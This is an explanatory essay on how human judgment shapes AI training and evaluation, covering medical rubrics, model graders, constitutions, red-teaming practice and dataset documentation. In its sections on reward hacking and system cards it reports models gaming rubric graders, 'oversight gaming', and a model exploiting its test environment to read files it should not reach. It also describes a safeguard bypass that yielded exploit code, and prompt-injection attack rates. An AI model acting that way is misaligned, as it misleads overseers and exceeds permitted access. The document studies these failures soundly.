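The experts' rubrics were for testing. For training, a model wrote both the tasks and the rubrics, following instructions that Zhang and colleagues publish. For travel planning, the instructions were to write criteria only about what the user explicitly asks for and to add no implicit requirements. That is sensible for train tickets, but it would be dangerous in the swollen cheek case, because if the user asked only about paracetamol, the rubric would have no criterion for urgent care.

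The model also received the highest reward for tasks that the agent completed about half the time, since those are the most informative for training. The rubrics therefore partly reflect what was hard for the agent at the time, as well as what makes a good itinerary.

### HealthBench and its successor

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. A smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, uses 34 standard criteria across 3,671 conversations. For each conversation in this version, OpenAI kept a criterion only if most of the physicians who considered it agreed it was appropriate.

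Physicians also checked whether answers met these 34 criteria, and OpenAI published their verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other. Both rates ranged from 55% to 75% in OpenAI's analysis, which used a different measure from the 22.5% figure. The grader's macro F1 score, which balances its accuracy on met and unmet criteria, was 0.709 out of 1. These results cover only criteria that had already passed a test of agreement. The published verdicts can't be used to check the grader this way on the other 48,500 or so criteria.

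Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. If the toothache prompt didn't mention whether the user had a fever, two dentists might make different assumptions and reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

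The researchers also had three models classify the wording of the criteria. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, meaning they called for an evaluation and not just a check of facts or procedure. The share ranged from 71% to 91% depending on the model, so the exact figure is uncertain. But a good score on HealthBench clearly reflects both medical knowledge and agreement with physicians about what makes a good answer.

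Some of those views depend on the country. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 conversations for Japan, changing details such as emergency numbers, drug names and insurance rules. If they had changed only the drug's name in a case about cough syrup, the rubric would have penalised a correct statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. They then graded 18 models with both the adapted version and a plain translation. The models' rankings were similar, but this hid many differences in individual judgments. The verdict changed for 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they simply repeated the grading.

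OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026 and covers questions from clinicians. According to OpenMFM's review, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), 190 physicians contributed to the benchmark, and OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. At least three physicians reviewed each task, and a criterion could be worth from −10 to +10 points. Answers lose 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so one with 4,000 characters loses about 5.9. OpenAI added this penalty to stop long answers from scoring well just by covering more ground, but in setting the rate it also decided how much weight to give the reader's time.

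The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

OpenAI writes in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and other evaluation criteria. It presents these as ways to measure its models and doesn't say whether it also uses them as rewards.

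### How reliable are model graders?

Model graders are now very good at checking clear criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with human labels on 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion. The outputs were research reports and records of coding agents at work. Graders were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50. On reports, the best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7, and human annotators scored 94.5 against the final labels. On coding, the best grader, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4, and human annotators scored 90.5.

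In one of the errors, an agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords or mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused by citing the rule. The criterion was that the agent should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the grader marked it as met because the agent had kept the key secret.

Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including any that required a subjective preference. This was necessary for reliable labels, but it means the high scores don't show how well graders handle criteria about values.

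Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own answers when grading. On programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. Such mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, where the standard was the majority verdict of five models, self-preference distorted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4. Not every model favoured itself; Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was harder on its own answers.

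The bias was stronger for penalties, communication and emergency referrals than for accuracy, so the criterion "advises urgent care" would be among the more vulnerable. Using several models as graders reduced the bias in the tests with objective answers but did not eliminate it.

OpenMFM notes that GPT-5.4 also graded HealthBench Professional. A bias the size of GPT-5's would be much too small to explain the 15-point lead over physicians, but it could easily explain the 1.1-point lead that GPT-5.4, used outside the clinicians' version, had over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

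### Learning to satisfy the grader

A grader's mistakes matter more in training than in testing, because the model can learn to exploit them. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions. One set of runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured how much of this new credit a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

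With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The grader accepted part of a criterion as the whole, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the one the criterion required. A model trained on such grades might tell the user with the swollen cheek to "monitor the swelling" and still get the points for recommending urgent care.

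A better grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No criterion in the researchers' data carried a penalty, and many rewarded including particular content. The evidence that this caused the decline is only correlational, but the risk is familiar from exams graded against a checklist of expected points.

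In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model extra reward for particular words, blessings, a set format or praising its own answer. The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score on it from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding the reward for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Real graders' biases are probably subtler, so the experiment shows how a known bias can take over training but doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

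*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria each time the grader scores a group of answers, so that the model can't rely on a fixed template. This would make the reward harder to exploit, but someone reconstructing a training run would need to know which criteria applied at each step as well as the full rubric.

### Sixteen principles and 180,000 comparisons

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried replacing human labels about harm with 16 written principles. Most were slightly different wordings of an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. A model answered provocative prompts, criticised its own answers using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote them. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. They then had a model compare pairs of answers, again using one random principle at a time, and used its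 choices to train a reward model.

While human annotators still supplied about 135,000 comparisons about helpfulness, the method produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, an average of more than 11,000 per principle. Most of the human judgment about harm therefore went into choosing and wording the principles. The researchers described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and recommended that a wider group of people revise them in future.

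Some important decisions could not be worked out from reading the 16 principles. When the model reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, it was usually almost certain of its choice. The researchers limited its recorded confidence to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses. If the model was 98% sure that the referral to a pharmacist was less harmful than the paracetamol figure, its recorded confidence would be 60%, the same as a three-to-two vote among annotators.

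### Who writes the published principles?

In 2023, Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, among other sources. In January 2026, the company replaced the list with a long constitution that explains its reasons. The constitution has a few absolute prohibitions but mostly relies on Claude's judgment.

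Anthropic is unusually open about who wrote Claude's constitution. It names the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author and credits Joe Carlsmith with significant parts. It also sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and it expects to keep revising the text. But readers can't see which comments Anthropic rejected, and the constitution doesn't include the more detailed guidelines that Anthropic also gives Claude. The constitution mentions where to draw the line on medical advice as one subject for such guidelines, and someone asking about paracetamol would want to know where that line is.

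OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. It keeps dated versions online, so anyone can compare the wording before and after a change. The document ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and ranks those businesses' instructions above the user's. OpenAI originally planned to use it partly as guidance for the people who produce training data, so the same text could influence a model through annotators' work as well as directly.

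Both companies have experimented with public input. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and Buyl and colleagues took their 21 principles from it. To be included, a statement needed support across groups of voters who tended to disagree with each other. This kept any one group from dominating, but it also left out the questions that divided people most, which the model still has to answer.

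In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and declined others. In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority, since OpenAI could overrule them.

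### What the model has to decide for itself

Written principles leave a lot of discretion to the model that applies them. In the first Model Spec, OpenAI wanted its models to give medical information without giving "regulated advice". The daily maximum for paracetamol is printed on the packet, so it looks like information. Telling a particular person with a swollen cheek how much to take today looks more like advice. The model has to decide where information becomes advice.

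Anthropic's 2026 constitution recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the best way to respond to all of them. It also suggests that Claude might be more open about maximum doses with someone who is probably a doctor, while remembering that people can lie. This guidance addresses the conflict between the interests of the many people with toothache and the few with liver disease more directly than "be helpful" or "avoid harm" does. But Anthropic doesn't specify how much to inconvenience the many to protect the few. Claude must estimate who is asking and weigh their interests.

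Anthropic says Claude also uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations, model answers and rankings of possible answers. If Claude misreads the text early on, the error could affect later models without any change to the published text.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how reliably older Claude models follow their principles in unfamiliar situations (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. Teaching the reasons for a principle seems to have carried over to new situations better than training on the expected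 response.

Another Anthropic publication, *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is less encouraging. In it, Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carried over and others didn't. Together, the two accounts are a reason to treat a published constitution as evidence of what Anthropic wants, and to test separately how Claude behaves.

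### Are written criteria easier to inspect?

The text of written criteria is easier to inspect and challenge than a set of preference pairs. A patients' group that saw the toothache rubric could object that dose information deserves more than 3 points, and a developer could work out in seconds how the group's proposal would change the ranking. With preference pairs, the group would first need a statistical analysis to discover that annotators had favoured urgent care, and the analysis might not show why. People with no technical training can also read written principles, but they could not read a reward model.

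But a published rubric can make the process look more open than it is. The group couldn't tell whether the dentist had considered a criterion about liver disease and dropped it, or how often the grader had accepted "monitor the swelling" as urgent care. Graders have leanings, as the work on concept discovery found for legal advice, and these affect every verdict the wording leaves open. The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues suggest both problems are serious. The weak grader gave undeserved credit under a readable rubric, and a better grader still rewarded answers that judges without the rubric thought were worse.

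Some projects have published part of what is missing. Hisada and colleagues released the successive versions of each criterion, the source of its text, and the physicians' reasons for changing it. The graders that Zheng and colleagues use give a short explanation with every verdict. That explanation may not reveal what determined the verdict, but an outsider can still compare it with the answer. If the grader passed "monitor the swelling" and explained that the answer "addresses the need for care", a dentist would spot the mistake.

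## What do red-teamers decide when they test a model for harm?

A dentist reviewing a model's answers can catch a mistake about a swollen cheek only if somebody has asked the model about one. Red-teamers choose many of those questions. Researchers usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer. This rate depends on both the model and the decisions of the people who ran the test.

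### Which harms are in scope?

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, most of them automated. Some gave instructions little more specific than "make the AI behave badly". Others named a single area, such as medicine or cybersecurity, and defined each type of harm within it.

The researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions to target different harms at different levels of detail, and had an AI attacker follow each version against five models. The harm named in the instructions affected the results nearly as much as the model under test. A typical change of harm area shifted the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Attacks also succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%), although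 other differences between the five originals may explain that gap. People might respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker, but it's hard to dispute the researchers' main conclusion that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms nobody told the testers to look for. For example, if the instructions cover only weapons and hacking, a clean result isn't evidence that the model handles questions about paracetamol safely.

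Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, argue that choosing which harms to test for is a value judgment, and that AI companies mostly make it in private. Companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content, but they rarely say how they decide what counts as harmful or whether their own teams are the right people to decide.

The essay compares red-teaming with content moderation, the work of removing harmful posts from social media. Platforms first relied on their own employees, whose early approach amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees often underestimated harms to women, marginalised ethnic groups and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. AI companies now test for much the same categories of harm, and often start with their own staff and intuitions. Red teams may therefore have the same blind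 spots, but Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have little evidence about which harms commercial red teams miss.

The evidence is better for researchers who build red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. The paper divides the work into three stages: deciding what red-teaming is, building the dataset and evaluating the model's answers. All 22 had a background in computer science. Only three worked in industry, so the study is a better guide to research practice than to company red teams.

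The participants' training shaped how they understood red-teaming. Twenty treated it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts, a view the researchers link to reinforcement learning. These participants wanted to cover that space, find varied prompts and succeed often. The other two came from language processing and treated red-teaming as a classification problem, like detecting hate speech, with labels to check the results against. To test a model's answers about paracetamol, the first group would look for as many different prompts as possible that produce a dangerous dose, while the second would start with examples of dangerous and safe answers. Either group could do this without consulting a toxicologist or a patient, and none of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science on red-teaming.

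When participants reused a dataset, they usually inherited its definition of harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare four widely used datasets, whose definitions would lead to different questions about an answer that gives the paracetamol figure:

| Dataset | How it defines harm | What would decide the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | By people's preferences between answers | Which answer annotators judged more harmful |
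| AdvBench (2023) | As a breach of the model's alignment or safety constraints | Whether the model was supposed to refuse |
| BeaverTails (2023) | By whether someone got past the safeguards and the answer was unsafe | Whether the answer was unsafe once the safeguards had failed |
| HarmBench (2024) | By a standard list, including violence, hate and self-harm | Whether the question fits a category on the list |

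People also make choices within these definitions. One participant mostly selected prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another participant's team built a dataset about stigma and kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels. Anyone who reuses the resulting datasets inherits these decisions too.

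### Who does the testing?

Companies have recruited very different people for red-teaming. Gillespie and colleagues describe how OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4, mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Anthropic had earlier hired several hundred crowdworkers, who provoked its model and judged the answers. Employees usually have more job security than crowdworkers, but they may be unable to refuse a task or raise concerns publicly. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, add that non-disclosure agreements often hide how the work is done.

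For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, only two of them women, who did red-teaming or worked closely with it in companies, universities and government projects. The red teams were small and often junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a "blue team" of 17 senior engineers who defended the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

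One of the women described how her company came to assign work by gender. At first, men did most of the testing for AI-generated pornography. Some found it affected their lives outside work, and men who expressed discomfort left or moved to other tasks. Managers thought women were less likely to quit, and eventually women did all of this testing. This is one participant's account, so it can't show how common the practice is.

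Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said the team had to "take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Gillespie and colleagues point out that content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. Red-teamers face an additional strain because they have to invent harmful scenarios themselves, perhaps by thinking like a harasser or a trafficker. This can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. There is still little research on how often red-teamers suffer it.

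These conditions can affect the results as well as the testers. Someone who finds a subject unbearable may test it less thoroughly, and the report could show fewer failures. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the work is safe for testers. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who called an event safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, since people may avoid therapists because of stigma or not realise they need help.

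Some organisers have opened testing to the public. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make leading language models produce harmful content. The organisers removed enough technical barriers for novices, including children, to take part. The event showed that a much broader group could do the work, but any resulting change depended on the goodwill of the companies that made the models.

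Public testing can also produce more material than people can review by hand. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study had helped run a competition that generated over two million interactions. When a program reviews most of the results, whoever selects the program still determines what counts as harm, even though a wider public chose the prompts.

Another approach is to match testers to the people a harm might affect. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study organised sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque, using 22 categories of risk that he set in advance. A second participant studied real users' attempts to misuse a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards. Fixed categories make it easier to check that testers have covered everything planned, whereas categories drawn from the conversations can reveal unexpected harms but depend more on the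 researcher's interpretation.

Ren and colleagues give an example of what affected users can add. Psychologists helped a company develop an AI therapy product that used established psychological questionnaires. Users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them these questionnaires, and long assessments made some anxious or resistant. The company shortened the questionnaires and arranged for a counsellor to follow up when testers showed signs of distress.

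This is a single case, and neither study compares matched testers with other testers on the same model. As noted earlier, different groups rate the same answers differently, which is a reason to expect them to notice different failures. However, Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to keep explaining their marginalisation can become exploitative, especially if they are unpaid.

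### What kind of user do testers imagine?

A red-teamer who imagines an attacker will check whether someone posing as a nurse can get the model to reveal a dangerous dose. One who imagines a person with liver disease and a toothache will ask an ordinary question and check whether the answer includes a warning. A model could pass the first test and fail the second.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their participants rarely specified who was at risk and tended to overlook where and how people would use the model. Nineteen of the 22 participants tested only single messages. "How much paracetamol can I take?" looks harmless on its own, but after an hour of messages about despair it could suggest a risk of suicide.

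Language and law also matter. One participant asked whether long hours on a phone would damage a user's eyesight. The English answer was harsh, with a joke about going blind, while the Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another participant, who had moved abroad for research, struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the two countries' laws differed.

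When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers included teenagers, people who believe things easily, and "only consumers" of an e-commerce platform. Few of the red-teamers had drawn on research with users. One red-teamer's company had surveyed older people about false information from AI weather and disaster alerts and found that they were unlikely to trust the technology again after one bad experience. A tester who imagined only an attacker would probably have missed that harm.

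### What counts as a failure?

Many researchers use someone else's standard for what counts as a failure. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an original definition of harm in only five and no definition in another 23. In many cases the standard came from an earlier dataset, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or the prompt for a model acting as judge.

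Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 answers from two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Depending on the evaluator and the model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, so the differences between evaluators came entirely from the other 112. In one disputed case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demanded a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

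The choice of evaluator could change which model looked safer. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged answers from Llama-2 as harmful in 3.5% of cases and from Llama-3 in 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier gave the opposite order, 4.4% and 1.9%, though that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A researcher who labelled the answers by hand found little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%. Some of the disagreement came from errors by the moderation tool. Most of the Llama-3 answers that it flagged but the researcher did not were refusals, often of requests about weapons.

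Other disagreements involve a real choice. Wan and colleagues distinguish between whether a model did what the user asked and whether its answer could cause harm. If someone asks for a dangerous dose of a medicine and the model confidently gives an amount that happens to be safe, the model has complied but its answer would hurt nobody. In their own labelling, they counted compliance as enough for weapons and hacking, even if the steps would not work, but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. That rule is reasonable, but a single researcher applied it, and others might draw the line elsewhere.

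Red-teamers must also decide how to treat scores and repeated attempts. When a model scored harm from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3% if only 5s did.

Repeated attempts can make an even larger difference. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 2% chance of succeeding on each attempt has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports success rates over repeated attempts from tests with Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI systems. The tests examined whether instructions hidden in untrusted content could redirect an AI agent towards harmful actions. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its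 predecessor. Because OpenAI reports the number of attempts, readers can avoid comparing these figures with single-attempt results.

### How serious is a failure?

In June 2026, a dispute over severity took two of Anthropic's models offline. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

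Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's reasons for considering the bypass minor. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The AI industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass is, so Anthropic proposed one with several partners, including Amazon. Its four criteria are how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it.

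These criteria suit attacks on safeguards but would be a poor guide to many other harms. A model might give someone with liver disease the standard paracetamol limit without any warning. The answer would score near the bottom on capability because nobody has bypassed a safeguard and the figure is already on the packet, but it could still injure the user. A developer that ranked all its findings on this scale would tend to put harms to ordinary users last. A broader scale would also need to cover how badly a person could be hurt, how many people might be affected, and whether they could recover.

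### Which findings lead to a change?

A serious finding doesn't always lead to a fix. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, when a major redesign would be expensive. On the fifth day of one exercise, a red-teamer's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

In another case, red-teamers testing weather-prediction software gained access to its underlying systems, where they could pause its sensors, and generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers at first thought the more entertaining reports might help promote the product, but later ordered the red-teamers to stop. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Junior testers in such a dispute have little power to insist on a redesign, since the people who must approve it are often the ones it would embarrass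 or delay.

Regulation can narrow which harms companies act on. One expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. The test could catch banned terms but not misleading answers in acceptable language. An e-commerce engineer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, which she thought would be enough to escape regulators' attention.

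In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, Anthropic considered the bypass minor, yet within weeks it had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding requests more often. A company's response evidently depends on how much pressure it is under as well as how severe the finding is, and the person who reports the finding may be able to apply very little pressure.

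A developer also has to decide what kind of change to make. When Anthropic found child-safety problems in Mythos 5, it dealt with most of them by changing the standing instructions for its Claude.ai chatbot, and left changes to the model's training for future releases. Changing the instructions is quicker than retraining the model, but it doesn't protect people who use the model through other companies' products. Recording these problems only as "resolved" would hide this difference. Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how many of the problems red-teamers find are ever fixed.

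### What do recent system cards disclose?

Developers publish some of these decisions in system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety that accompany new models. The choice of which harms to test is often the easiest to find. The GPT-6 Astra card describes tests for users under 18 in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. A card from Anthropic has sections on child safety, self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. OpenAI also makes clear that in many tests, an answer passes if OpenAI's own safety policies allow it. The score therefore reflects OpenAI's judgment, and an answer the policies allow will pass even if a reader thinks they shouldn't allow it.

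The cards name some outside testers. OpenAI names Gray Swan, and Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Opus 5. An organisation's name helps readers judge its independence and technical expertise, but they learn less from it about the individual testers' backgrounds. Those backgrounds matter more when testing for self-harm or political bias than when testing whether a model can break into a computer network.

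Severity ratings also appear in the cards. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on simulated versions of its employees' coding tasks and recorded about 53% fewer flags for misaligned behaviour "at severity 3 or above" than for the model's predecessor. Anthropic discloses that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and gave transparency as its reason for reporting it. To check that rating, an auditor would want to know how the partner rated the incident and why.

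OpenAI dates the changes it makes to its card. Six days after publication, it clarified that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. It also explained more precisely what counted as "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. These notes show that the developer's account of a failure can change after release, but they omit the positions of people who disagreed. The announcement about Fable 5 comes closer to a record of disagreement, but one party to the dispute wrote it. Readers would need Amazon's and the government's own accounts to weigh the other side.

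### What could developers publish without helping attackers?

Red-teamers have good reason to keep some results secret. A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards may work for anyone who copies it, and the developer may need time to find a fix. Publishing a technique also makes it easier to find, and ease of finding is one of Anthropic's four criteria for severity. Feffer and colleagues don't publish their full set of attacks and answers, but they offer it on request to researchers and to safety teams at the affected developers.

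This argument applies much more to attacks than to the judgments around them. Where the exact instructions are too risky to release, Feffer and colleagues recommend describing their main features, such as the area of harm, the testers' expertise and how the instructions define harm. A developer could disclose that it tested medical advice with single messages in English and did not test other languages. A patients' group would learn a lot from that disclosure, which would be of little use to an attacker. A detailed list of untested weapons risks might be more useful to an attacker, so broad categories would be safer there.

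A company can also safely publish its severity scale, as Anthropic's proposal demonstrates. It can safely publish how it selected its testers, including their expertise, languages and employment status, and whether they had any say over the scope. If a team is as small as the four interns, the company should combine that team's details with those of other teams. Otherwise, managers could easily work out who had complained.

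Rejected findings are harder to publish, and how much a developer can disclose depends on why it rejected them. If it accepts that a weakness is dangerous but considers it too expensive to fix, publishing the details could expose users to attack. The developer could still report how many such findings it has, the broad type of harm and who made the decision. But if it rejects a finding because it considers the model's answer harmless, it can hardly claim that publishing the answer would be dangerous. Suppose a red-teamer reports that the model gives the maximum dose of paracetamol without mentioning liver disease, and the developer decides that this is acceptable. The developer could publish the question, the answer and its reasons, and let doctors and patients respond.

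## What do datasheets record about human decisions, and what do they miss?

A developer can publish its reasons for a judgment only if somebody has written them down. The best-known way to record them is a datasheet, a structured document that explains how and why people made a dataset and how others should use it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset should come with one. More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

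### A form borrowed from electronics

A capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, has a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Small differences between capacitors can cause serious trouble in a finished circuit. Gebru and colleagues argue that flaws in a dataset can similarly spread through a machine learning system.

The comparison with electronics datasheets works less well for value judgments. Electronics has international standards for making and testing parts, and a buyer who doubts the figures on a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor. No instrument can measure whether "harmful" was the right label for an answer about paracetamol, so a reader depends much more on the written record.

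The datasheet template has seven sections: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (which includes labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. A few questions concern human judgment, including "Who was involved in the data collection process" (with a follow-up about pay), "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" and "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" The preprocessing section also covers whether anyone cleaned or labelled the data, whether they saved the raw version, and whether their software is available.

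Suppose the developer of the painkiller data answers all of these honestly, reporting that contractors earned $15 an hour, that each pair has a label for the preferred answer, and that it kept the original text. A reader would still learn nothing about the instruction to "prefer the more helpful answer unless it could cause harm", the two annotators who disagreed with the other three, or the engineer who chose majority rule. The developer could add these details in the space for other comments at the end of every section, but no question prompts it to. The most obvious place to mention the three-to-two split is under the question about errors and noise, but reporting it there would present the disagreement as a defect.

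Gebru and colleagues did not mean their questions to be complete, and they expected people in different fields to adapt them. They also wrote that datasheets were not a tool for tracking versions, although a new version of a dataset should come with an updated datasheet. The template has no obvious place to record a change in the guidelines halfway through annotation.

### What later forms add

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a form for documenting datasets used in language technology. They ask for the age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of both the annotators and the people who developed the guidelines. The datasheet template has no question about guideline writers. But a data statement can describe these writers without including the guidelines themselves.

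Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, wrote 25 questions specifically about annotation. The table compares their form with the two earlier ones.

| Form | Annotators | Instructions | Disagreement | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Who took part and how the creators paid them | No question | No question, apart from the one about noise | No question |
| Data statements | Demographics and training | Who developed the guidelines | No question | No question |
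| CrowdWorkSheets | Selection, screening, demographics and pay | The exact text, and how the developers chose and tested the wording | Patterns of disagreement and their possible sources | How individual answers relate to the final labels |

Díaz and colleagues illustrate their form with an invented dataset of 20,000 tweets that annotators rate for toxicity. The developers in the example recruit people who have experienced online harassment, to give their views more weight. They also pick several tweets that they all consider clearly toxic and reject any annotator who disagrees. This resembles OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT. A reader could object to the developers' test only because the form includes a question about which perspectives they screened out.

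Even this form has no question about who could overrule an annotator, or about which version of the instructions applied to which labels if the wording changed during the project.

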